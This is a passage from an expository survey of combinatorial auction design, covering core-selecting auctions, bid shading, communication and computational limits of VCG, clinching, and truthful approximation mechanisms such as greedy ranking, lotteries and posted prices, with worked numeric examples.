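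This argument uses only the core's conditions that no bidder loses money and that the seller and all but one of the bidders could not do better without the remaining bidder. A designer who dropped the conditions on other groups would therefore get the same result.

Goeree and Lien also rule out auctions that always find market-clearing prices, even when goods are substitutes. Suppose two bidders with nearly identical values compete for four identical licences, and each values one licence at 10, two at 18, three at 24 and four at 28. Each should get two. VCG charges each of them 28 − 18 = 10, or 5 per licence, but at that price both would want a third licence, which is worth 6 to them. A market-clearing price must therefore be at least 6. The outcome at that price is in the core but differs from VCG's, so no auction can produce market-clearing outcomes in equilibrium for all values.

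Rostek and Yoder extend the equivalence with VCG to auctions in which bidders can also sell what they own. VCG is outside the core when the bidders differ greatly, so a regulator using an auction mainly to move spectrum between existing holders is unlikely to reach the core by switching to another payment rule.

### How much shading costs

Goeree and Lien calculate how bidders would bid under the nearest-VCG rule, with values independent and evenly distributed as in the earlier calculation of VCG revenue. Bidder 1's value for the pair ranges from 0 to 2, and each small bidder's value for its licence ranges from 0 to 1. Bidder 1 still bids its true value, because if it wins it pays the sum of the small bids.

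Suppose a small bidder with value v raises its bid b by a tiny amount e. With probability e/2, this turns a loss into a win and gains the bidder v − b, since a bidder that only just wins pays its full bid. The increase also raises the bidder's price by e/2 whenever bidder 1's value lies between b and the sum of the two small bids. The probability of this is half the other small bidder's average bid. The two effects cancel when b is below v by half the other's average bid. If both small bidders reason this way, each bids its value minus 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17), or zero if its value is less than that.

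The auction then achieves 98% of VCG's welfare and 91% of its revenue, and its outcomes are on average 26% further from the true core than VCG's. Its average revenue is 0.53, compared with 0.58 for VCG and 0.71 for core prices if everybody bid honestly.

Ausubel and Baranov separately did the same calculation and reached much the same result for independent values. But they doubt that independence is realistic. The two small bidders might be companies planning to use the same technology in different regions, so a high value for one would suggest a high value for the other. In Ausubel and Baranov's model, the small bidders' values are identical with some probability and otherwise independent, and neither small bidder knows which is the case. Bidder 1's value is always independent of theirs.

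The proxy rule improves as that probability rises. When values are independent, a small bidder with a low value bids zero, hoping that a stronger partner will cover the cost. When values are certain to be identical, neither small bidder can have a stronger partner. If both bid the same amount, each pays half of bidder 1's bid, and neither can lower its price by bidding slightly less. Honest bidding is then an equilibrium, the allocation is efficient, and revenue is a third higher than under VCG. The table shows average revenue at the two extremes, calculated from Ausubel and Baranov's bidding formulas.

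| Rule | Independent values | Identical values |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nearest to VCG | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Proxy rule | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The rule nearest to VCG gains much less from correlation. When the small bidders' values are identical, they bid two thirds of their values, revenue is only about 4% higher than under VCG, and the auction loses about 3% of the possible welfare. So Ausubel and Baranov's reply supports core-selecting auctions in general better than it supports this rule, which is the one governments have mostly used.

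The proxy rule's result also depends on which equilibrium the bidders play. When the small bidders have identical values, there is another equilibrium in which one of them bids honestly and the other bids zero. Average revenue is then 0.42, less than under VCG. The proxy rule earns more than VCG if the small bidders' values tend to be high enough that they ought to win two auctions in three, but VCG's revenue advantage grows if they ought to win only one in three. Ausubel and Baranov expect bidders' values to be substantially correlated in spectrum sales, so they conclude that policymakers may have good reasons to choose a core-selecting auction.

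### In the laboratory and in spectrum sales

In *The Performance of Core-Selecting Auctions*, Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott tested core-selecting and VCG auctions in the laboratory with bidders who did not know each other's values. The two produced efficient allocations about equally often, but the core-selecting auctions produced core outcomes more often and raised more revenue. They did so even with independent private values, the case in which Goeree and Lien calculated that VCG does better.

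A core-selecting auction can earn more than VCG even when bidders stay fairly close to the equilibrium. If the small bidders in Goeree and Lien's model lowered their bids by half as much as the theory predicts, the core-selecting auction would earn 0.62 on average, compared with 0.58 for VCG. This may not carry over to spectrum sales, because a telecommunications company with specialist advisers and billions at stake may bid closer to the equilibrium than a laboratory subject does.

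Australia, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are among the countries that have sold spectrum through core-selecting auctions, raising many billions of dollars, according to *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*. In the British format, as Ausubel and Baranov describe it, prices first rise round by round while bidders say how much spectrum they want. Bidders then submit sealed package bids, and the regulator, Ofcom, charges the core prices closest to the VCG prices. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned to sell landing rights at New York City's three airports under the same pricing rule, but a lawsuit by the airline industry stopped the sale.

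A regulator may have good reason to use core prices even if bidders offer less than their true values. It has to defend the result to the losers, who can argue only from the bids they made, and under core prices no group of losers can show that it offered more than the winners paid.

### Using what the seller already knows

Goeree and Lien's theorem assumes that a bidder might value everything at zero. *Weakest Bidder Types*, by Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, drops this assumption. Suppose the government knows beforehand that a licence is worth at least 1 to each small bidder. The paper starts from a rule that compares the chosen outcome with one in which bidder 2 has the lowest values the government considers possible, whereas VCG compares it with one in which bidder 2 is absent. With bidder 2's value at 1, the total would be 1 + 2 = 3. Subtracting the 2 that bidder 3 gets leaves a price of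 1 for bidder 2, and bidder 3 pays 1 by the same calculation. The two prices total 2, so the outcome is in the core. Honesty is still a dominant strategy because neither price depends on the winner's own report.

If the government knows only that a licence is worth at least 0.8, the same calculation gives prices of 0.8 each. These total 1.6, which puts them outside the core. The paper proves that in this situation no core-selecting auction can make honesty a dominant strategy. Its auction therefore raises the prices to the nearest point in the core, (1, 1). These are the same prices as without the government's knowledge, but each small bidder can now gain at most 0.2 by misreporting, instead of 1, because the government won't accept a bid below 0.8.

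The government's knowledge has to be correct. If a licence were in fact worth only 0.7 to bidder 2, that bidder would win it and owe 0.8. The paper leaves the case of slightly mistaken knowledge for future work.

They also tested their rules on 600 simulated auctions with 64 or 128 goods, giving the seller between one and 16 randomly generated facts about each bidder's values. The more the seller knew, the less bidders could gain by misreporting. But that knowledge rarely made full honesty possible, since it moved truthful prices from outside the core to inside it in 2% of the auctions with one fact per bidder and in 4.2% with 16. In 7.5% of the auctions, the seller earned nothing under the standard core-selecting rules, because payments of zero were already in the core.

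### The most equal core division

Ruling out side deals does not guarantee the seller a reasonable share. In Maniyar's example, a seller has three licences and two buyers, who value one licence at 10 and 8. VCG charges them nothing, and so does any rule that picks the lowest revenue in the core. Maniyar instead looks for the most equal core division, counting the seller as a participant. A division qualifies if, for every number k, its k poorest participants together receive at least as much as the k poorest would under any other core division.

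When buyers are substitutes, there is exactly one most equal division. The seller receives some amount σ, and each buyer receives the smaller of σ and their VCG payoff, so no buyer gets more than the seller. The payoffs must add up to the total value, which determines σ. In the example, the total value is 18 and σ is 6, so the buyers pay 4 and 2, and everyone ends up with 6. When buyers are not substitutes, there may be no most equal division, but the two-licence auction has one. It gives the seller 2 and the two small bidders 1 each, as the nearest-VCG rule would if everybody bid honestly.

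Buyers have an incentive to understate their values. If the buyer who values a licence at 10 reports a value of only 1, the total value appears to be 9 and σ falls to 4. That buyer's payoff then appears to be 1, their whole reported value, so they pay nothing for the licence instead of 4.

No other truthful auction reaches this division either, unless the seller's VCG payoff is always at least as high as every buyer's. By Maniyar's uniqueness result, a truthful auction that always ends in the core must charge VCG payments. In the core, a buyer who values everything at zero pays zero, so hᵢ in that buyer's Groves payment must equal the VCG amount, W₋ᵢ. Since hᵢ doesn't depend on the buyer's own report, it equals W₋ᵢ for every other report too.

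Maniyar therefore replaces the auction with a bargaining game. Each buyer receives the efficient bundle, and the seller proposes how to divide the total value. Buyers respond in turn, and anyone who refuses leaves with an exit payment while the others go on bargaining. Every equilibrium ends in the most equal division. But the exit payments depend on how much each buyer adds to the total value, so the rules can only work if everyone already knows the values that an auction is meant to reveal.

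## What bidders must report and the auctioneer must compute

Maniyar's bargaining game assumes everyone knows the buyers' values, but an auctioneer has to collect them. In VCG, each bidder must report a value for every bundle they might win. With m items there are 2ᵐ − 1 bundles, or 1,048,575 for 20 items and more than a billion for 30. The auctioneer must then find the division of items with the highest total reported value, which can take a very long time even when there are few bids.

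### How much information an efficient auction needs

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that, with two bidders whose values are unrestricted, any procedure that always finds the efficient allocation must transmit at least as much information as one bidder's complete list of values, even if both bidders are honest. Many auctions run in rounds and ask for prices on only a few bundles at a time, to try to find the best allocation before anyone has revealed everything, but this result means they can't guarantee it.

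A simplified version of the argument uses an even number of items. Each bidder values any bundle with more than half the items at 1 and any bundle with fewer than half at 0. A bundle with exactly half is worth 0 or 1, and only the bidder knows which. Each possible bidder 1 has a mirror-image bidder 2, who values a half at 1 exactly when bidder 1 values the other half at 0. Their total value is 1 however the items are divided between them.

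If two different mirrored pairs exchanged the same messages, they could swap partners and each bidder would still send the same messages, so the procedure would choose the same allocation for both new pairs. But at least one new pair could reach a total of 2, and any allocation that achieves this gives the other new pair 0 when it could have had at least 1. No allocation is right for both, so each mirrored pair must produce a different sequence of messages. Each half-sized bundle doubles the number of pairs, so the longest sequence must contain at least one bit per half-sized bundle.

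Finding the best allocation of 40 items between two bidders can require them to communicate at least 138 billion bits, or 164 years of nonstop typing at 200 keystrokes a minute. The same bound applies to any procedure that guarantees more than half the possible welfare. The proof uses cases where total welfare can only be 0, 1 or 2, so an allocation that achieves more than half the maximum must achieve all of it. Two bidders can guarantee half by bidding for all the items as a single lot.

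These are worst cases. Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions for which the average burden grows exponentially, though they don't claim those distributions are realistic. The burden can be much smaller if the auctioneer already knows something about the bidders' values.

| What the auctioneer knows about values | Finding the best allocation | Coming close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At least 2ᵐ − 1 numbers | Exponential communication to guarantee more than selling one lot, if bidders are few |
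| An extra item adds less to a larger bundle | Still exponential | Half the welfare with one number per bidder and item |
| The items are identical | At least m numbers | Any fixed accuracy, with communication that grows like log m |
| Gross substitutes | One price per item is enough to confirm it | Any accuracy with manageable communication |

Adding bidders with simple preferences can make the problem harder. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) shows this for auctions with XOS bidders, who value a bundle at the maximum of several additive valuations. If these bidders are honest, a manageable amount of communication is enough to guarantee an approximation ratio (optimal welfare divided by achieved welfare) of about 1.58. Adding bidders who each want one particular bundle worsens the best possible ratio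 to 2 in large auctions, even though each added bidder can describe its preferences briefly.

In the hard cases, the items form a grid. Each XOS bidder wants items from their own row, and each newcomer wants a whole column. The best allocation gives the XOS bidders a few columns that suit all of them and leaves the rest to the newcomers, but finding those columns takes too much communication.

### The cost of working out a value

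The communication bound assumes that bidders already know their values. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* describes a delivery company bidding for an extra job. To find out what the job would cost, the company must compare its best routes with and without the new delivery, and finding each set of routes is a hard optimisation problem. It therefore has to decide how much effort to put into working out the cost.

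Whether a bidder should pay to learn its value depends on the rivals' bids, even in a second-price auction. Suppose a bidder thinks an item is worth either 0 or 10, with equal chance, and can find out which for a fee of 2. If the best rival bid is 1, the bidder should skip the investigation and bid the average value of 5, for an average payoff of 4. Investigating first would yield only 2.5. If the best rival bid is 9, investigating is again a mistake, because the bidder would gain at most 1 from winning, which is less than the fee. The fee is worth paying only if the best rival bid is between 4 and 6. Bidding one's best estimate remains dominant once the investigation is over, but neither investigating nor skipping the investigation is best against every rival bid.

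Larson and Sandholm show in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* that bidders may spend effort working out their rivals' values. This can happen in equilibrium in second-price auctions and in VCG auctions of several items, if bidders can't predict what their calculations will reveal. When calculation is free but time is limited, bidders for a single item spend all their time on their own value. With several items, they may still work out rivals' values, because they must choose which bundles to evaluate.

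Larson and Sandholm's "Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents" proves that no mechanism that asks bidders only for their values can have all four of these properties: it leaves the work of valuation to the bidders, its outcome depends on their reports, they have no reason to misreport, and they have no reason to investigate one another's values.

Even a tiny cost of bidding can reduce the seller's revenue. In an example by Rothkopf, one bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 and the other's between 5 and 10. The first bidder can't win with a value below 5, so if bidding costs anything, that bidder won't bid in those cases. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, but the average price falls from 4.58 to 3.33.

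Limiting the number of bids saves effort, but bidders must then choose which packages to bid on. *Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions* (2025) studies this choice for traders who may bid on only a few packages of electricity. A trader allowed as many bids as there are plausible price scenarios can bid on the best package for each scenario. With fewer bids, choosing the packages is a hard optimisation problem.

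### Finding the winning bids

Suppose every bidder has managed to produce a short list of bids, of which at most one can win. *Pricing Valid Cuts for Price-Match Equilibria* (2025) gives the standard formulation of winner determination, the auctioneer's task of choosing which bids to accept. Each bid gets a variable that equals 1 if the bid wins and 0 if it loses. The auctioneer maximises the total of the winning bids without selling more of any item than is available or accepting two bids from the same bidder.

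Winner determination is NP-hard even if each bidder wants only one bundle. If every bid is 1, the auctioneer has to find the largest collection of bundles that don't overlap, which is the set packing problem. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) cites a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio much better than the square root of the number of items, unless P = NP. VCG payments also require the optimum without each winner, so an auction with 20 winners involves 21 such problems.

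Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to typical auctions. According to Nisan and Segal, solvers by 2006 could find exact optima for hundreds of items and thousands of bids, and near-optimal allocations for thousands of items. More recently, *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* used the commercial solver Gurobi on 400 simulated auctions with 64 or 128 goods and 250 or 500 bids. Computing the core prices nearest to VCG, which requires computing the VCG payments first, typically took 1.7 seconds, and the slowest case took almost nine minutes.

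Auctions of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve. *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) found that 20 structural features of an auction predict fairly accurately how far a simple greedy rule will fall short of the optimum. It also found that neural networks did not beat conventional integer-programming solvers on standard benchmarks.

The solvers succeed partly because bidders report so little. With 64 goods, one bidder's complete list would contain about 18 quintillion values, compared with 500 bids from all the bidders together. These timings support Nisan and Segal's view that communication is the more severe bottleneck in practice. A solver can find the best allocation for the bids it receives, but those bids leave out any bundle that bidders had no time to bid on.

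### Why a nearly optimal allocation is not enough

An auctioneer who can't find the exact optimum might use a fast approximate algorithm and keep the VCG payment formula. Suppose one bidder offers 6 for item a and another offers 10 for a and b together. A greedy rule accepts bids in order of price per item and skips any that conflict with a bid already accepted. The first bidder wins a because 6 is more than the second bidder's 5 per item, and b goes unsold. Without the first bidder, the second would have won both items, which it values at 10, so the formula charges the first bidder 10 for an item worth 6. The first bidder therefore loses 4 by bidding honestly, but would have paid nothing by bidding below 5 and losing the auction.

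The lie would also have raised welfare from 6 to 10. Whatever algorithm the auctioneer uses, each bidder's payoff under the VCG formula rises with the total of their own true value and the others' reported values. A bidder therefore gains by lying only when the lie leads the algorithm to an outcome with a higher total.

Nisan and Ronen asked which algorithms rule out such improvements. An auctioneer can rule them out by fixing a list of permitted allocations in advance and finding the exact best one on the list, because this is VCG with fewer outcomes. For example, the auctioneer could permit only allocations that give everything to one bidder. The best of these is easy to find, but with ten bidders and many items it may achieve only a tenth of the possible welfare.

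They proved that, apart from exceptional cases involving ties, no other kind of algorithm makes honesty dominant in a combinatorial auction with the VCG formula. Suppose an algorithm chooses allocation y for one set of reports but not for a second set, even though y is the best allocation for the second set among all those the algorithm ever chooses. If the bidders in the first set are replaced one at a time with bidders who place an enormous value on their share of y, the algorithm must keep choosing y, since otherwise some bidder would gain by lying. If those bidders are then replaced one at a time with the bidders from the second set, the algorithm must still choose y for the same reason, which contradicts the assumption.

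Restricting the list of allocations leads to strange results. Suppose the list omits just one allocation, and each bidder wants exactly the bundle that allocation would give them. The bundles don't overlap, so everyone could be satisfied, but the auctioneer must refuse somebody an item that nobody else wants. Unless P = NP, every fast algorithm that keeps VCG truthful will sometimes do this. The results are worse for problems such as buying the cheapest route through a network whose links have different owners, where a truthful mechanism with VCG payments is either exactly optimal or can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

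These theorems cover only the VCG formula and its weighted variants, so they don't rule out other payment rules designed for approximate optima. Nisan and Ronen left open whether the theorems extend to randomised algorithms.

### Letting bidders improve the algorithm

Since bidders lie only to help the algorithm, Nisan and Ronen propose a second-chance mechanism that lets them help it without lying. Each bidder submits values and an appeal, a small program that takes everyone's reports and suggests different reports to run the algorithm on. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each suggestion, then picks the outcome with the highest total value according to the original reports.

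In the example with bids of 6 and 10, the first bidder can report 6 honestly and submit an appeal that replaces this bid with zero. The greedy rule then gives both items to the second bidder, for a total of 10. The auctioneer chooses this allocation because the original total was only 6, and the first bidder pays nothing. Nisan and Ronen also have the auctioneer try each bidder's bid at zero, which keeps participation voluntary for bidders who submit no appeal.

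If everyone is honest, the outcome is at least as good as the one the algorithm finds by itself. A bidder who knows of a useful lie can do at least as well by telling the truth and putting the lie in the appeal, though honesty is not a dominant strategy in the usual sense. This argument assumes bidders look for weaknesses only in the algorithm. A bidder who could predict the other bidders' appeals might still gain by lying to improve the results of those appeals. The auctioneer must also limit how long each appeal can run, and too short a limit may rule out the lies bidders want to test.

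### Shorter bids and fewer questions

A bidding language determines how bidders can describe their values. In the simplest, the XOR format, bidders list values for individual bundles and can win at most one of them. XOR can express any values, but the lists become unmanageable as the number of items grows. Bichler, Milgrom and Schwarz observe in *The FUEL Bid Language* that analysts therefore limit such auctions to small enough problems. In the OR format, a bidder can win any combination of their bids that share no items. A bidder who values 20 items independently then needs to report only 20 numbers, instead of about a million in XOR.

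The OR format can't express a wish for only one of two similar licences. A bidder who values either licence at 10 but has no use for both would have to bid on just one, and the better choice depends on which one the rivals want less. So honest bidding is a dominant strategy only for bidders whose values the format can express. The US Federal Communications Commission combined the two formats for a planned spectrum auction. Bidders could win any compatible bids within one group but not bids from different groups. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm and New Test Problems for Spectrum Auctions* uses this structure to speed up winner determination.

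In another approach, preference elicitation, the auctioneer asks bidders questions only as the answers become necessary. If two people value a painting at more than 50 and a third values it at less, the third need not say how much less. But the communication bound still applies, so no sequence of questions can avoid exponential communication in every case. Nisan and Segal noted in 2006 that no simulation had handled more than about a dozen items.

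The auctioneer may have to ask bidders more questions to find the VCG payments than to find the allocation. One way to find the payments is to repeat the allocation procedure without each bidder in turn, which multiplies the communication by at most the number of bidders plus one. In *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, Lahaie and Parkes (2008) found that verifying the payments takes no extra communication when there is a single item, or when each bidder wants only one of several different items. When there are several units of each good, they found cases where no method is substantially better than repeating the procedure.

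### Ascending auctions and clinching

In an ascending auction, bidders don't have to state their values. The auctioneer raises the price, and bidders say how many units they want at each price. If everyone pays the final price per unit, large bidders have a reason to ask for fewer units than they want. Ausubel removed this incentive in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (2004) with a rule called clinching. Whenever the total demand of a bidder's rivals falls below the supply, that bidder immediately wins the difference at the current price.

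In his example, five identical licences are for sale, and no bidder may win more than three. Bidder A values successive licences at $123 million, $113 million and $103 million, and bidder C values them at $125 million, $125 million and $49 million. Bidders B, D and E have lower values. By the time the price reaches $65 million, E has left and C has reduced its demand to two.

| Price | Change in demand | Demand of A, B, C, D | Licences clinched |
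|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | D gives up a second licence | 3, 1, 2, 1 | One by A |
| 75 | B leaves | 3, 0, 2, 1 | One by A, one by C |
| 85 | D leaves | 3, 0, 2, 0 | One by A, one by C |

At 65, A's rivals want only four of the five licences, so A is certain to win one and buys it at that price. By the end, A has paid 65 + 75 + 85 = 225 for three licences and C has paid 75 + 85 = 160 for two. These are the VCG payments. For example, A pays 225 because the other bidders would have got a total value of 475 from the five licences without A, but get only 250 with A taking part.

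If both paid the final price of 85 for every licence, A would pay 255 and gain 84. If A instead cut its demand to two when the price reached 75, the auction would end there and A would gain 86. One licence would then go to D, who values it at 85, instead of A, who values it at 103. With clinching, A gains 114 by bidding honestly.

Clinching also lets winners reveal less. A never has to work out or disclose how much more than 85 its licences are worth, though Larson and Sandholm show that ascending auctions can still give bidders a reason to investigate their rivals. The guarantee of honesty is weaker than in sealed bidding. Honest bidding is ex post truthful, which means it is each bidder's best strategy if the others bid honestly too, whatever their values. It isn't dominant, because a rival could, for example, plan to quit as soon as A stayed in beyond a certain price. Clinching is also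 used in auctions for bidders with limited budgets.

In 2006 Ausubel extended the method to several kinds of goods that are substitutes, crediting units to each bidder at current prices as rivals' demand falls. Lamy (2009) reviews the limits of such formats in *Ascending auctions*. Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti showed that an auction that only raises prices and sets one price per item, the same for every bidder, can't always produce VCG payments, even when goods are substitutes. The licence example shows the difficulty, since A pays an average of 75 per licence and C pays 80.

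Sven de Vries, James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra showed that ascending prices can reach the VCG payments if the auctioneer sets separate prices for each bidder and bundle and the bidders are substitutes. But they found that this can fail if even one bidder's values violate gross substitutes. In the earlier two-licence auction, where one bidder wants only the pair, the VCG payments are zero, but the auctioneer must raise prices above zero to find out whether the two small bidders together will outbid that bidder.

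Debasis Mishra and David Parkes solved this by giving the winners discounts from the final prices, which produces VCG payments for any values. Their auction may have to continue after settling who wins what, to collect the information it needs to calculate the discounts. From then on, a bidder's answers affect only what others pay, so the bidder gains nothing by answering honestly. An ascending auction avoids this problem if it raises prices only for bidders who are currently losing, but Lamy proved that no such auction can produce the VCG payments for all values, even with discounts.

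## Truthful mechanisms that accept an approximate optimum

An auctioneer who can't find the exact optimum can still give bidders no reason to lie, but must give up some welfare. The loss depends on what the bidders want, whether the auctioneer may use lotteries, and how strong the guarantee of truthfulness has to be.

### Searching a shorter list

Nisan and Ronen's theorem leaves one way to combine a fast algorithm with VCG payments, which is to find the best allocation on a fixed list of permitted ones. Computer scientists call such a rule maximal-in-range. The list must be short enough to search quickly but varied enough to include a decent allocation whatever the bidders want.

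Shahar Dobzinski, Noam Nisan and Michael Schapira proposed a list of allocations that either give all the items to one bidder or give each bidder at most one item. Each bidder then reports only m + 1 numbers for m items, and the best allocation on the list is easy to find. The guarantee holds for subadditive valuations, under which a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts.

With 100 items, at most ten bidders can get ten or more items each in the true optimum. If those bidders account for at least half of the optimal welfare, the best-off of them has at least a twentieth of it, so giving that bidder everything would yield at least a twentieth. Otherwise, bidders with fewer than ten items account for more than half. Each of them must value some single item in their bundle at a tenth or more of the bundle's value, so giving each of them that one item would also yield at least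 a twentieth. With m items, the approximation ratio is at most 2√m.

The argument fails when items are complements, because each item may be worthless alone. An older list handles this by dividing the items into k chunks and never splitting a chunk. Each bidder then reports 2ᵏ values, which is manageable if k is around log m. But a single division may put items that two bidders need into the same chunk. Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, use many random divisions, enough that any k items fall into different chunks in at least one of them. Take the bidders who get the most value per item in the true optimum, until their bundles total about k items. These bidders have roughly k/m of the optimal welfare, and some division lets the auctioneer satisfy all of them. (Selling everything to one bidder covers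 the case where a single bundle has more than k items.)

When k is about log m, the ratio is of order m/log m. Qiu and Weinberg prove that no list with manageable communication improves on this by more than a constant factor. For subadditive valuations, a more elaborate version of their list improves the ratio from order √m to order √(m/log m), which is close to the best any list can achieve.

These guarantees are weak. For 1,000 items with complements, m/log m is about 100. The guarantees also matter only when there are many bidders, since with few bidders, selling all the items as one lot does better.

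### Ranking bids when each bidder wants one bundle

A fast algorithm can be truthful with payments other than VCG's if bidders' preferences are simple. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, consider single-minded bidders, who each want one particular bundle and place no value on anything that doesn't include it. They cite a report that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand were nearly single-minded, because each typically wanted all the locations in one area.

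The auctioneer uses the greedy rule, accepting bids in order of price per item. In one example, the items are a and b.

| Bidder | Bundle | Bid | Bid per item | Result | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | a | 10 | 10 | Wins | 9.50 |
| Green | a and b | 19 | 9.50 | Loses | 0 |
| Blue | b | 8 | 8 | Wins | 0 |

Total value is 18, compared with 19 if Green had won. The VCG formula would charge Red 19 − 8 = 11, which is more than Red bid. Instead, each winner pays a threshold price, the lowest bid that would still have won. Red pays 9.50 because it had to stay ahead of Green's bid of 9.50 per item. Blue pays nothing because Red's bid had already eliminated Green, so any bid from Blue would have won.

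Honesty is a dominant strategy because a winner's own bid doesn't affect the threshold. A bidder who exaggerates to win a bundle they would otherwise lose pays at least what the bundle is worth to them, and one who understates risks missing a profitable purchase. Misstating the bundle doesn't help either, because a smaller bundle is worthless to the bidder and a larger one can only raise the threshold. The same argument works for any ranking in which bidding more, or asking for fewer items, never turns a winning bid into a losing one.

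The choice of ranking determines how much welfare the rule can lose. Suppose one bidder offers 1.01 for a single item and another offers 100 for all 100 items. Ranking by price per item accepts the 1.01 bid and rejects the 100 bid. Ranking by total bid fails when one bidder offers 1.01 for all 100 items and 100 others each offer 1 for a different item. Lehmann and colleagues divide each bid by the square root of the number of items in it, which gives the optimal allocation in both cases. In general, the optimal welfare is at most √m times the welfare this ranking achieves.

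The proof compares each accepted bid with the bids from the optimal allocation that it blocks. An accepted bid for w items blocks at most w of these bids, because they don't overlap. If r is the accepted bid divided by √w, then a blocked bid for s items is at most r√s, because it ranks no higher. The blocked bids cover at most m items in total, so the square roots of their sizes sum to at most √(wm). Together they are worth at most r√w√m, which is √m times the accepted bid. A factor of √m is close to the best that any fast algorithm can guarantee, even when everyone is honest.

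This approach fails as soon as a bidder is interested in two bundles. Suppose Red bids 10 for a, and Green values b alone at less than 10 and the pair at more than b. Ranking by price per item gives Green the pair if Green bids more than 20 for it, and only b otherwise. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, the extra price of the pair over b can't depend on Green's report. If Green values b at just under 10 and the pair at just over 20, Green gets the pair, so the extra price must be at most about 10, or Green would lie to get b alone. If Green values b at 0 and the pair at just under 20, Green gets b, so the extra price must be at least about 20, or Green would lie to get the pair. No price meets both conditions, so no payment rule can make this allocation rule truthful.

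### Turning a fractional optimum into a lottery

Randomised mechanisms can handle bidders with more complicated preferences. Lavi and Swamy's *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming* first assumes that the auctioneer can award fractions of bundles. The best fractional allocation is then the solution to a linear program, which a computer can find quickly, so the auctioneer can charge exact VCG payments for it. The mechanism must then turn the fractional allocation into one that awards only whole bundles.

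Suppose three bidders each want a pair of items. The first values a and b together at 10, the second values b and c at 9, and the third values a and c at 8. Any two pairs share an item, so only one bidder can win, and the best whole allocation is worth 10. The best fractional allocation gives each bidder half of their pair, for a total of 13.50. Whatever the three values are, the fractional optimum is worth at most 1.5 times the best whole allocation. This largest possible ratio, 1.5, is the integrality gap.

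Lavi and Swamy divide the fractional allocation and the payments by the integrality gap. If the gap is 3/2, a bidder who was allocated half of a pair of items is now allocated a third, which the auctioneer treats as a one-in-three chance of winning the whole pair.

| Bidder's value | Fraction | Payment for the fraction | Chance of winning | Price if they win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 1 |
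| 9 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 1 |

Expected welfare is 9, which is 13.50 divided by 1.5. An honest bidder who values a pair at 10 gains 3 on average. Claiming a value of 20 would raise this bidder's chance of winning to 2/3, but it would also raise the price to 9 and reduce the average gain to 0.67. The lottery is truthful because the fractional VCG mechanism is truthful, and dividing everyone's payoff by the same fixed number doesn't change which report is best.

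This works in general only if the scaled-down fractions always correspond to a lottery over allocations that the auctioneer can carry out. Lavi and Swamy show how to construct the lottery in polynomial time from any approximation algorithm whose analysis also bounds the gap. The mechanism then has the same ratio as the algorithm, which for combinatorial auctions is of order √m. When bidders can't list all their values, the auctioneer can ask which bundle they would buy at given prices, but truthfulness is then guaranteed only ex post.

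Bidding truthfully maximizes a bidder's gain only on average over the random draw. If the bidder with value 10 knew that the draw would let them win only if their chance were 2/3, they would gain 1 by claiming 20. Lavi and Swamy's mechanism also wastes welfare when the problem is easy. If only one of the three bidders took part, that bidder would win with probability 2/3, and otherwise the items would go unsold. With an integrality gap of ten, a bidder with no competition would lose with probability 9/10.

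The original construction was also slow because it depends on the ellipsoid method, which is known to perform poorly in practice. Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler (2014), in *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation*, replaced the ellipsoid method with a faster one that makes the approximation ratio slightly worse. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2014) gives another faster method, but it guarantees only approximate truthfulness.

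### Posted prices

The auctioneer can avoid asking buyers for their values by running a sequential posted-price sale. Each item has a price, and buyers arrive one at a time and take the bundle of remaining items they like best at those prices. A buyer's choice can't change the prices that buyer faces, so no buyer gains by misrepresenting their preferences. The buyers don't need to be present at the same time.

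Prices that are too high leave items unsold, and prices that are too low let early buyers take items that later buyers value more. Suppose a seller has one item and knows the independent distributions from which the buyers' values are drawn. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a good choice is the price p at which the item sells with probability 1/2. The seller then earns p/2 on average. Each buyer has at least an even chance of finding the item still available, and a buyer who values it above p can then buy it and gain the difference. Together, the buyers therefore gain on average at least half of the expected amount by which the highest value exceeds p. The seller's and buyers' average gains add up to at least half of the expected highest value.

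A seller who must accept or refuse each buyer on arrival cannot guarantee more than half of the expected highest value. Suppose the first buyer values the item at 1, and the second values it at 100 with probability 1% and at 0 otherwise. The expected highest value is 1.99, but the seller gets an expected value of 1 whether they sell to the first buyer or wait for the second.

Michal Feldman, Nick Gravin and Brendan Lucier extended the guarantee of one half to many items and XOS buyers, with prices based on each item's average contribution to the optimum. The seller must know the distributions, and a small sample can miss rare, very large values that dominate the average. The median is less sensitive to such values but harder to define for many items, because the price of one affects whether the others sell. Paul Dütting and colleagues showed in 2024 that there are always prices at which every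 item sells with probability one half, but their method for finding such prices takes exponential time.

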